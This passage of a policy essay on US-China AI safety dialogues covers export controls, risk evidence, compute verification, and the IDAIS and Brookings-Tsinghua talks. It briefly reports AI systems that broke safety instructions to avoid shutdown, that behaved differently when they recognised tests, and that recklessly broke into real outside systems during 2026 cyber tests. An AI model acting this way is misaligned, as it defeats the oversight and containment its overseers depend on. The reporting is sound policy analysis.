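Travel to the United States has its own obstacles. Under a 2020 presidential proclamation, many Chinese graduate students and researchers cannot enter on study or research visas if they have ties to institutions that support China's military. Conference visitors usually need a different visa, but security checks on applicants in sensitive fields can take months. Under American export rules, telling a foreign national about controlled technology can count as an export, even at a meeting inside the United States. Published research is generally exempt, so participants are safest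 if they discuss papers that are already public.

Many American politicians distrust talks with China. Kimmel describes a camp that believes China gives up little in negotiations and uses long ones to delay change. These critics also cite weak enforcement of past promises and Chinese companies' copying of American models. Kimmel thinks these points are fair but don't justify giving up on narrow cooperation. He asked seven former officials with experience of China to rate 12 possible subjects for official AI talks, and they gave only two a better than even chance of progress. Six people from unofficial talks and AI safety were more hopeful on nearly every subject. Both groups are tiny and come from Kimmel's own contacts, but organisers should probably expect more scepticism from government than from participants in unofficial talks.

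Supporters of dialogue sometimes answer sceptics with arguments that could deepen Chinese distrust. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), the former diplomat Jeannette Chu argues that talks let the United States see what China is doing, understand its vulnerabilities and learn "how to exploit" them. That may persuade Congress, but it would also confirm some Chinese experts' fear that joint tests of AI models are a cover for gathering intelligence.

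### Why chips and safety don't trade well

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese participants often raise the subject. Singer says the United States should refuse, as it did in 2024, to relax these restrictions in exchange for Chinese commitments on safety. His article gives little direct argument against such a deal, but it does suggest that if extreme risks threaten China too, China should want safeguards for its own sake, without American concessions. The United States would also struggle to recover chips already sold if China broke its commitments, which are difficult to check.

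Many Chinese experts see the restrictions as the source of the distrust. According to Geopolitechs, they find American safety proposals hard to believe while the United States treats China as a rival and keeps tightening its controls. They also doubt that one president's promise would survive Congress or the next election. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers to focus on narrow subjects where both sides clearly share the risk.

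Chips may also be worth less in a bargain than they seem. By May 2026 the Trump administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese AI companies, but Beijing was holding up the purchases. Lizzi Lee, a specialist on the Chinese economy who also contributed to DigiChina's forum, says the companies want the computing power, but security officials fear dependence on American technology.

Scientists can't grant export licences, so participants in an unofficial dialogue can't bargain over export controls. The best approach is to let Chinese participants state their objection to the controls at the start, record it, and move on. But official talks may keep reviving the subject. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that the two governments held their first AI dialogue of 2026 as part of their trade negotiations.

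### Choices for an organiser

A dialogue limited to Americans and Chinese is quick to arrange and can go into technical detail, but it depends on a single relationship. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several official dialogues, including talks on climate change. A few participants from other countries could keep an unofficial group going during such a crisis. But if every region has a seat, participants will tend to make speeches. The UN's scientific panel on AI also already offers broad representation.

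A reasonable compromise is a core of Americans and Chinese with a few people from countries that contribute something the work needs. Britain has government testers who have already examined a Chinese model, and French or Swiss developers could represent those who publish model weights outside the United States and China. The organiser should be able to say what would fail without each additional country. Developing countries are more likely to accept the results if their scientists can review drafts and try the tests themselves.

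The venue affects who will attend. If the meeting is in China, Chinese participants don't need exit permits and Chinese officials can attend easily, but employees of American AI companies may not want to go. In June 2026 Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan. They say he was suspected of breaking Chinese law, while the US government says they held him improperly. Meeting in the United States raises the visa problem. Switzerland or Singapore is fairer to both sides, but Chinese participants still need permission to leave, so the organiser should apply months ahead and name substitutes. Video calls avoid travel, but people speak less freely when someone may be recording, and they can't talk privately over dinner.

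Every source of money also raises suspicion. If an AI company pays, outsiders will suspect that it wants rules that favor it. Government money gives officials a say in the agenda and can disappear after an election. A Western foundation that campaigns on AI risk may seem to Chinese participants to have already made up its mind. Under a 2017 law, foreign nonprofits also need a Chinese partner and police registration to hold events in China. If the money came from the Chinese state, American critics could easily attack the project for accepting it.

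Each side could pay for its own travel while a neutral host covers the venue. The organiser can raise the remaining money from several funders, limit each to perhaps a quarter of the total, and publish their names. If one funder becomes a liability, as Cyrus Eaton did for American Pugwash, the organiser can drop them without cancelling the next meeting.

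## Agreeing on the danger and finding a shared technical task

American and Soviet physicists in the 1950s could work out on paper what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, and they would get the same answer. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the energy released. The bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in March 1954 released about 15 megatons, a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, so it could flatten buildings ten times as far away, over a hundred times the area.

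The Bikini bomb released about two and a half times the energy its designers expected, and experts argued for years about how much harm low doses of fallout did. Despite these uncertainties, it was clear that a war with such weapons would ruin both sides, and that only the few governments with the bomb could start one.

Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI. People use "AI risk" for several dangers with different causes, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

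### The dangers and the evidence for each

The best-documented serious danger is that criminals, spies or armed forces will use AI to break into computers. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes what Anthropic's Mythos model and similar systems did in a few weeks of testing in spring 2026. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. On a test of how well models reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

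These flaws are as useful to defenders, who can repair them, as to attackers. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) were uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI, but they found that criminals and groups linked to governments were already using it.

The evidence is thinner for biological weapons, where the main worry is a terrorist or a small group. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. These precautions do not show that a novice could succeed. An attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill, and Bengio and colleagues found it hard to say how much of an obstacle these still are. The United Nations panel thinks AI is lowering the expertise required, but it lists the question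 among the gaps in the evidence and calls the extent of the risk poorly understood.

In a loss-of-control scenario, the AI system itself causes the harm, although people built and deployed it. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless judged that AI systems at the time could not yet escape human control and leave people no clear way to regain it. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the events of 2026.

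Military use is the danger closest to Pugwash's own subject, and governments would cause it. An army might let an AI system choose targets, or rely on one that mistakes an exercise for an attack. Neither of the two big scientific assessments deals with military use. The UN General Assembly limited its panel to non-military matters, and the *International AI Safety Report* has no chapter on it. Outsiders also have little to study, since armed forces rarely publish their failures.

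Social harms usually come from companies selling a product and people using it, without anyone intending a disaster. Some are beyond dispute, such as the spread of faked sexual images of women and children, but others, such as harm to workers, are still unclear. The United Nations panel cites research that found young Americans doing worse in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish research that found almost no effect on jobs or wages.

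A meeting on "AI risk" in general would therefore need computer security specialists, virologists, military planners and labour economists, who would have little to say to one another. The interests of the United States and China also vary from one danger to the next. Neither government wants a terrorist to make a virus, but each wants its own armed forces and intelligence services to have good AI.

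### How far the experts agree

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The nominating governments include China but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American universities. The report makes no policy recommendations.

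The UN panel has 40 members, two of them American and two Chinese, who serve as individuals, as Pugwash's participants did. Its July 2026 report is blunter about control, saying that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) will follow their instructions, and that cases in which they did not are accumulating. It also says that government experts mostly see the test results developers choose to share.

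Both documents describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may choose a useless or harmful rule, while one that waits for proof may act too late. Nuclear scientists had less of this problem after Hiroshima. According to the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027. The panel also plans shorter briefs between annual reports, which it will need if the technology keeps changing at its present speed.

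The similarity of the two assessments is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and at least two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, advised on the earlier report. The UN report also cites it repeatedly. Not everyone involved accepted every sentence, either. The UN panel describes its text as a broad consensus and does not expect each member to endorse every point, and Bengio alone has final responsibility for the *International AI Safety Report*.

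Their disagreements became more public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said AI developers believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports that members of the UN panel objected to such language at an event in New York later that month. Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said investing in fear was not helpful. The journalist Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, complained that people treat AI risk either as the end of the world or as nothing to worry about.

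Barral works for a company that could lose money if the public became frightened of AI. Bengio has no such interest, but he also asked for a calmer discussion. He distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can "plausibly" extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. Most experts accept that models can find serious software flaws and sometimes disobey instructions, but they disagree about whether more capable models will do something catastrophic, and how soon.

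Three weeks later, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among about 400 scientists from 34 countries who signed an open letter calling for an international body to deal with AI systems capable of cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The body would set standards for containment, or keeping a model inside its test environment, and maintain a registry of serious incidents, with the registry eventually made public. Developers would at first have to isolate advanced models from outside networks and accept independent oversight. Despite the word "enforce" in the headline, the article doesn't describe any power to punish a developer or a country. The letter leaves more formal oversight for governments to work out.

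Bengio could sign the letter without contradicting what he had said in New York, because isolating a dangerous model during a test makes sense even if one doubts that AI will destroy humanity. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. That view is also compatible with the letter's main request, because engineers can agree on standards to prevent such failures. The harder disagreement is over who should supervise. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

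### Whether the 2026 break-ins created one shared threat

Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal what they had done. Google and Meta confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

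These incidents were minor compared with a hydrogen bomb, and people had made the first mistake in Anthropic's cases. But they gave both governments something concrete to discuss. Suppose a Chinese bank finds an intruder on its network and traces it to a server in California. The intruder may be a model that a company was testing, and nobody ordered the attack. Officials in Beijing can't know that, and they may retaliate for what they take to be an American operation. The same could happen in the other direction, and neither government gains from an attack that it didn't order and can't explain.

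Cyber-capable models are a poor basis for agreement, because each government has reasons to want them. The American government's first response was to restrict access. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to show GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" before the public release in July, so that officials could assess what the model could do. It had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of national security concerns about their cyber abilities. A Chinese official would have noticed that these steps protected an American advantage as well as the public.

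The United States and China share some interest in defending software. Computers in both countries run Linux and other common software, so a fix for a flaw protects Chinese hospitals as well as American ones, if they install it. But an intelligence service may prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it. Scientists could probably agree on how quickly to report flaws, though their governments might ignore the agreement when a flaw was valuable enough.

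Official Chinese publications are discussing loss of control more openly. In July, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quoted Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

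An essay in a party journal may help a dialogue even though it does not commit the government to anything. Chinese scientists who want to talk about loss of control can now point to a party publication that has raised the subject. Some of them may say that the break-ins they know about happened at American companies, so the Americans should fix the problems in their own laboratories first. That would be a fair point, and American participants should expect it.

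The fourth condition is therefore only partly met. The two countries don't share one danger that outweighs the others, but since 2026 both have wanted to solve at least one problem, which is how to keep a model inside its test environment and explain what happened if it gets out.

### Subjects on which the two countries' documents overlap

An organiser could look for other subjects in what each country has already written. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. They include regulations, technical standards, company policy papers and technical reports for new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the texts line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or type of regulation each discussed. Two authors then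 separately rated the countries' overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and discussed their disagreements.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that people can't interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; tests of models, including simulated attacks |
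| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data or computing power; legal liability; pilot projects |

The overlap is strongest on subjects where agreement requires little of anyone. Nobody favours unreliable software, and a promise to consult experts doesn't oblige anyone to follow their advice. Limits on computing power, which would restrain a developer, are in the bottom row. Starting with the top row would make for a pleasant meeting, but the organiser might learn nothing from it.

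The middle row is more useful, and dangerous capabilities are a good example. American documents discussed whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon than the internet already does. A think tank linked to the Chinese government also tested models for hazardous chemicals, but classed them as forbidden content, along with gambling and pornography. A test for forbidden content checks whether a model will name a poison, while a test for dangerous capability checks whether the answer would help someone who could not otherwise have made the poison. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft left it out. Scientists could usefully spend a meeting discussing why it was left out and what a good test would measure.

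Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that different groups discuss different subjects. Officials should discuss tests for abilities that affect national security, and how to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing advanced models. Standards bodies should deal with the reliability of commercial products. They suggest that scientists' dialogues such as IDAIS discuss using AI to make other AI systems safer, for example by having models do some of the testing. This subject looks more urgent now than in 2024, because people can't review everything today's agents do.

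The American findings are now dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, with much of the material drawn from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. The two countries may also use the same phrase with different intentions, and the paper says that common ground isn't necessarily where a dialogue would do most good. The table is best used to draft an agenda, which participants from both countries should then correct.

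### Work that rivals can share safely

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of joint research would do the least damage if the other side exploited them. They considered four areas that governments or earlier dialogues had proposed: verification methods, written procedures, shared computers and software, and model tests. For each, they asked whether the work might speed up dangerous AI everywhere, help one rival catch up with the other, expose secrets, or let a participant do harm, for instance by hiding a weakness in jointly written software.

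Testing models is a fairly poor choice for a shared task. Testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and these can also improve the model in ordinary use. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to think step by step produced much better answers, and developers have since built the instruction into some systems. Testing for cyberattack skills may also require details of real defences, though tests for bias or false statements would give away much less. Sharing computers is risky because a participant could use them for something else. Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against cooperating on either testing or shared computers.

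Written procedures and verification are the best candidates for a shared task. A procedure mostly records what each side already knows, so there is little to steal, though governments may try to slip in rules that favour their own companies. Verification can be designed to confirm one claim and reveal nothing else. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. They suggest developing the checking equipment in public and paying people to find weaknesses, in case the other side hides a flaw that would let it cheat.

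This assessment relied on judgement, without experiments or scores from a panel of outside experts, and it did not compare how much good each kind of work would do. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum co-led both studies, so they are not independent. But the reasoning is easy to check, and there is a precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

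A written procedure for containment would be a good first task. Before each test of a cyber-capable model, a separate team could try to reach an outside address from inside the test computer, and the test would go ahead only if the team failed. If a model still got out, the developer would report when it happened, which systems the model reached and how someone noticed. The report would not reveal how the developer built the model. Participants would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, and Bucknall and colleagues also recommend this as a subject for cooperation. The registry that the 400 scientists want would need the same definition.

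Two laboratories, one in each country, could try the procedure on their own computers and compare results within a few months. If they couldn't even agree on what to write in the report, the organiser would learn that a more ambitious project was premature before spending much time or money on it.

### Checking how much computing power a developer uses

Verification is a longer and harder task, as it was for the test ban. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of very large models, each would want to know that the other was complying. Neither would let foreign inspectors examine its models or code, but both might let them check the size of their data centres. That would help because training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips.

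Biden's order required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, an operation being one simple piece of arithmetic. The time such a training run takes depends on the number of chips, the speed of each, and the share of that speed that the developer manages to use:

days = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × share used × 86,400)

The last figure is the number of seconds in a day. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer uses 40% of that. With 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29 days. With 10,000 chips it takes 289 days, and with 1,000 it takes nearly eight years. A developer who wants to finish the model while it is still competitive therefore needs a large site. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, which would be hard to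 hide from a satellite or an electricity company.

Inspectors can use the same formula in reverse. If they find 10,000 such chips at a site and return after 90 days, they know that the site did at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations between the visits, even if every chip ran at full speed the whole time. No run of 10²⁶ operations can have started and finished in that period. Inspectors can reach this conclusion without seeing any files, but they need to know the type of chip, since a chip four times as fast would allow four times as much work.

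Two governments could cover a large share of the relevant sites, because the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters and China has 15%, according to the United Nations panel. But a limit near the size of today's largest models would leave American companies with both the best models and most of the chips, and China might object to it as the Soviet Union objected to the American plan of 1946.

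Counting chips is also a crude measure, because a site with enough chips for a forbidden training run may be using them only to answer customers' questions. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records of what the chips had done and some assurance that nobody had altered those records. Researchers have proposed building this record-keeping into the hardware. Bucknall and colleagues describe this work as nascent and say the devices would have to withstand tampering or have a backup, such as spot checks on chip shipments. Inspectors inside a data centre might also learn about its defences against spies.

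Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit. Suppose that each year researchers find ways to reach a given level of ability with a third of the computing power. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and 10,000 chips could train it in 32 days. Negotiators could lower the limit to keep up, but then inspectors would have to visit many more sites, including ordinary commercial ones. A limit on initial training would also miss gains from techniques applied afterward and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Bengio and colleagues say recent gains have come increasingly from these two sources.

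A developer could also spread a run across several places. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each have the same capacity as one with 100,000. If sending data between them wasted a fifth of the time, the run would take 36 days instead of 29, a small delay in exchange for avoiding inspection. Inspectors would have to add up all the chips that a company owned or rented, and watch for heavy traffic between its sites. They could do this for known companies, but a secret government programme that bought its chips through intermediaries would be much harder to find.

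Verification of this kind is therefore most useful against a large, open, commercial developer that might cheat a little, and least useful against a determined state. It may still be worth having, since companies train most of the leading models. The equipment doesn't exist yet, so scientists should present verification to their governments as a years-long research programme, with tests at real data centres before any treaty relies on it.

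Checks on training come too late for open-weight models that are already public. The United Nations panel warns that other people can retrain such models to remove the safeguards. But published models are useful for a dialogue because researchers in both countries can download the same one and study it without exchanging secrets. They could look for safeguards that survive retraining, with each group trying to break the other's. Any method that worked would be most useful to developers deciding whether to publish their next model.

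## Dialogues among AI scientists and what came of them

Chinese and Western specialists already meet to discuss the dangers of AI. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, counts 12 such dialogues. Two have left enough of a public record to examine: IDAIS, whose participants are mainly scientists, and the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, whose participants are mainly policy experts.

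### A guide for organisers

In October 2023 Guest and colleagues published detailed advice on running Track II talks about developers losing control of advanced AI. The advice was meant for talks with mostly technical participants from at least the United States and China.

They drew on three kinds of evidence. The first was past events with a similar purpose: Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, and a series of workshops on AI ethics that has brought together people from Eastern and Western countries since 2019. The second was the literature on Track II diplomacy, mostly two handbooks by people who run talks aimed at ending violent conflicts. The third was their own experience of AI policy, though they admit they had little experience of safety dialogues.

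Nobody has tested the guide's recommended rules by running some meetings with a rule and others without it, and three historical cases are too few to show which habits mattered. Fynn Heide, one of the guide's three authors, also helped to develop the first IDAIS meeting. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page by the research organisation FAR.AI, he went on to co-found the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. The page dates the first meeting to 31 October 2023, the day the guide came out, so the guide records what careful organisers believed before they had results to learn from.

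One of their main rules is that participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This lets people speak more freely and makes a good proposal less likely to become controversial because of who made it. Guest and colleagues are less sure whether to keep participants' names secret. Secrecy protects people who would face criticism at home for attending, but it also denies them credit and makes the meeting look less serious. They suggest publishing some of the names, and they don't think organisers could or should hide the names from governments.

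Guest and colleagues also want participants to investigate questions together instead of negotiating. Negotiators defend positions, while people working on a technical problem can discover that one of them is wrong. They expect this approach to produce more accurate beliefs about the risks and better working relationships after the meeting. A chairperson can help by opening with a shared goal and restating a speaker's view before answering it.

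The chairperson can also point out what is happening between the participants. The guide repeats a story from Peter Jones, who wrote one of the handbooks. Two groups in a dialogue each believed their own side's politics were messy and the other side's were orderly, so each waited for the other to move first. Jones told them they believed the same thing about each other, and the talks began to make progress again.

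When a discussion stalls, organisers can hand it to a small working group. People find it easier to talk in smaller groups, and organisers can choose members who know the subject or have something in common. Jones cites a group of Indian and Pakistani submariners, whose shared experience gave them a basis for trust that the wider meeting lacked.

Finally, Guest and colleagues suggest publishing a summary, even though they expect most of the influence to come from private conversations afterwards. Suppose an American laboratory would delay a risky model if it knew its Chinese competitors were worried too, and vice versa. If neither knows the other is worried, both release their models. A public statement signed by experts from both countries could prevent that mistake. It works best when well-known experts sign it, which is awkward if the organisers have promised to keep some of the names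 secret.

The guide also covers some AI terms that have slightly different meanings in English and Chinese. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an American talking about accidents and a Chinese colleague talking about spies may think they agree. Guest and colleagues recommend writing a glossary together, which an earlier study found useful in US-China nuclear security talks.

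The guide warns that a dialogue could do harm. Guest and colleagues had seen people become keener to build powerful AI after hearing about its dangers. So they suggest spending little time on military uses, because national security encourages people to think about winning. This advice fits a meeting about accidents, but it steers scientists away from the subject on which the two governments later agreed most easily.

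### The IDAIS meetings

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first IDAIS meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, FAR.AI's account of the meeting, they aimed to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments, and prepare to cooperate against the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

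The participants asked governments to make developers register models above a certain level of ability. They also wanted governments to define red lines and require developers to shut down any system that crossed one. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

It is hard to find any effect of the Oxford statement on policy. President Biden signed his order on reporting very large training runs the day before the statement appeared, so it can't have prompted the order. The AI safety summit at Bletchley Park opened the day after the statement appeared, when diplomats had already drafted most of the summit's declaration. None of the leading developers adopted the one-third target in the following year.

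In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and worked out what the red lines should be. The participants agreed on five. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without human approval;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its developers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

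Geoffrey Hinton and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, both signed. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among 16 that promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Having signed in March may have made it easier for Zhang to sign again in May. But the British and South Korean governments arranged the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic and OpenAI had published similar policies in 2023.

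The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was about enforcing the red lines. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, FAR.AI's announcement, lists three proposals. National AI safety authorities would agree on emergency plans, including registering models, reporting incidents, and setting warning signs that trigger a response. Before releasing any model above a certain level of ability, developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough. Governments and philanthropists would pay for research on how states can check each other's claims. The scientists wrote the statement in the first half of the meeting and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state.

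In the same announcement, Ya-Qin Zhang made the boldest claim about what IDAIS has achieved, saying that many governments, including China's, had used the group's statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for policies and regulations. This claim comes from the organisers, since Zhang was one of the four conveners and FAR.AI had launched the series. He did not name any such policy or any official who had used a statement.

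Some evidence fits his claim. On 9 September 2024, the day after the Venice meeting ended, a Chinese standards committee published a framework for AI safety. Its list of future dangers includes AI systems that copy themselves, acquire resources and seek power, which overlaps with two of the Beijing red lines. The committee's experts may well have read the statement, but they could also have found the same ideas in almost any survey of AI safety research from the previous ten years.

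A second possible case is the European code of practice for companies that build general-purpose AI, which the European Commission received in July 2025. It asks developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks before release and to report serious incidents, much as the Venice participants had proposed. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, so he could carry ideas from the dialogue into policy himself, as Jerome Wiesner could in the 1960s. But Bengio could have got the same ideas from several other sources, including the scientific report he was chairing, and the law behind the code already required companies to report serious incidents.

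In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai, just before China's main annual AI conference. Hinton, Yao and others signed a statement there. They pointed to new evidence that AI systems sometimes deceive their developers. They asked governments to require safety assurances from developers, set red lines that other countries can verify, and invest in AI that is safe by design.

A wider public campaign has since taken up red lines. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Hinton and Bengio, asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. There is little sign of an agreement. On 19 November 2026 President Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

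The requests became more specific with each meeting, from red lines in general to definitions of five red lines and then to ways of enforcing them. A standing group can refine its requests over time in a way that a single conference can't. The group has had less success in getting the United States and China to act on the results together, and the two governments have not adopted any of the five red lines as a joint limit on AI developers.

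### Brookings, Tsinghua and the Nobel laureates

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in October 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. The two sides had held 14 rounds by June 2026, about one every six months, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* They have published research reports separately, along with three reports on AI terms. The glossary that Guest and colleagues recommended in 2023 is therefore one of the few finished products of any dialogue between China and the United States.

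This dialogue covers AI and national security, which Guest and colleagues advised scientists to avoid. Its participants also have different backgrounds from those at IDAIS. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who discussed the dialogue on the Brookings podcast, both used to work in the US government, and Hass helped run an earlier state visit by Xi Jinping. People like them know which office handles a question and what an official can use, but they have less authority on technical matters than Bengio or Yao.

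Hass describes progress as "very jagged". Some rounds seemed to achieve nothing, and then the discussions suddenly became more productive. If he is right, a funder who judged the dialogue on any single year might close it too soon. But a dialogue that was never going to achieve anything would look much the same for its first few years.

Xiao Qian, Edelman's Chinese counterpart, says the unofficial talks have covered loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, biological risks and ways for the two countries to reassure each other. She thinks the talks are valuable because they reduce misunderstanding. She takes part in them, so this too is an insider's judgement, but it is a modest one because she doesn't say the talks changed any government's policy.

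In July 2026, Nobel laureates met near Rome with Pugwash's help and called for a treaty on AI in nuclear weapons operations, relying instead on public attention. A Nobel Prize attracts reporters and helps its winner reach influential people, but most laureates know no more about military computers than other educated people do. Just before the meeting, Pugwash held a consultation with specialists, which was closer to its older way of working.

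Governments have not taken up the laureates' treaty. On 19 November the leaders of China, Russia and the United States, the three countries with the largest nuclear arsenals, promised to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Four months is a short time in arms control, and the dialogue could still take up AI.

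### Official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, at the poorly prepared meeting that Hass called "shambolic". The American delegation complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement.

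Biden and Xi had more success in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no official AI dialogue until 2026, nearly two years later. Trump and Xi did say after meeting in Busan in 2025 that they would cooperate on AI, as Sun Chenghao notes in Xiao and colleagues' report.

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue between their governments. Hass later said that the announcement itself created pressure, because the presidents knew they would meet again in September and would need to show some progress.

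Trade officials did much of the preparation. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was willing to discuss shared risks. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. They focused on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also describes the AI discussions as part of "consultations on economic and trade issues".

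Xi visited the White House four days later, and the two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, and the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026".

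The channel has few details so far. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. The summit left the rivalry over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The foreign ministry had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, so responsibility for the talks may have moved to another department.

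On 10 November Bessent said he wanted the two countries to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep people in command of the technology. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports his speech, adds that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

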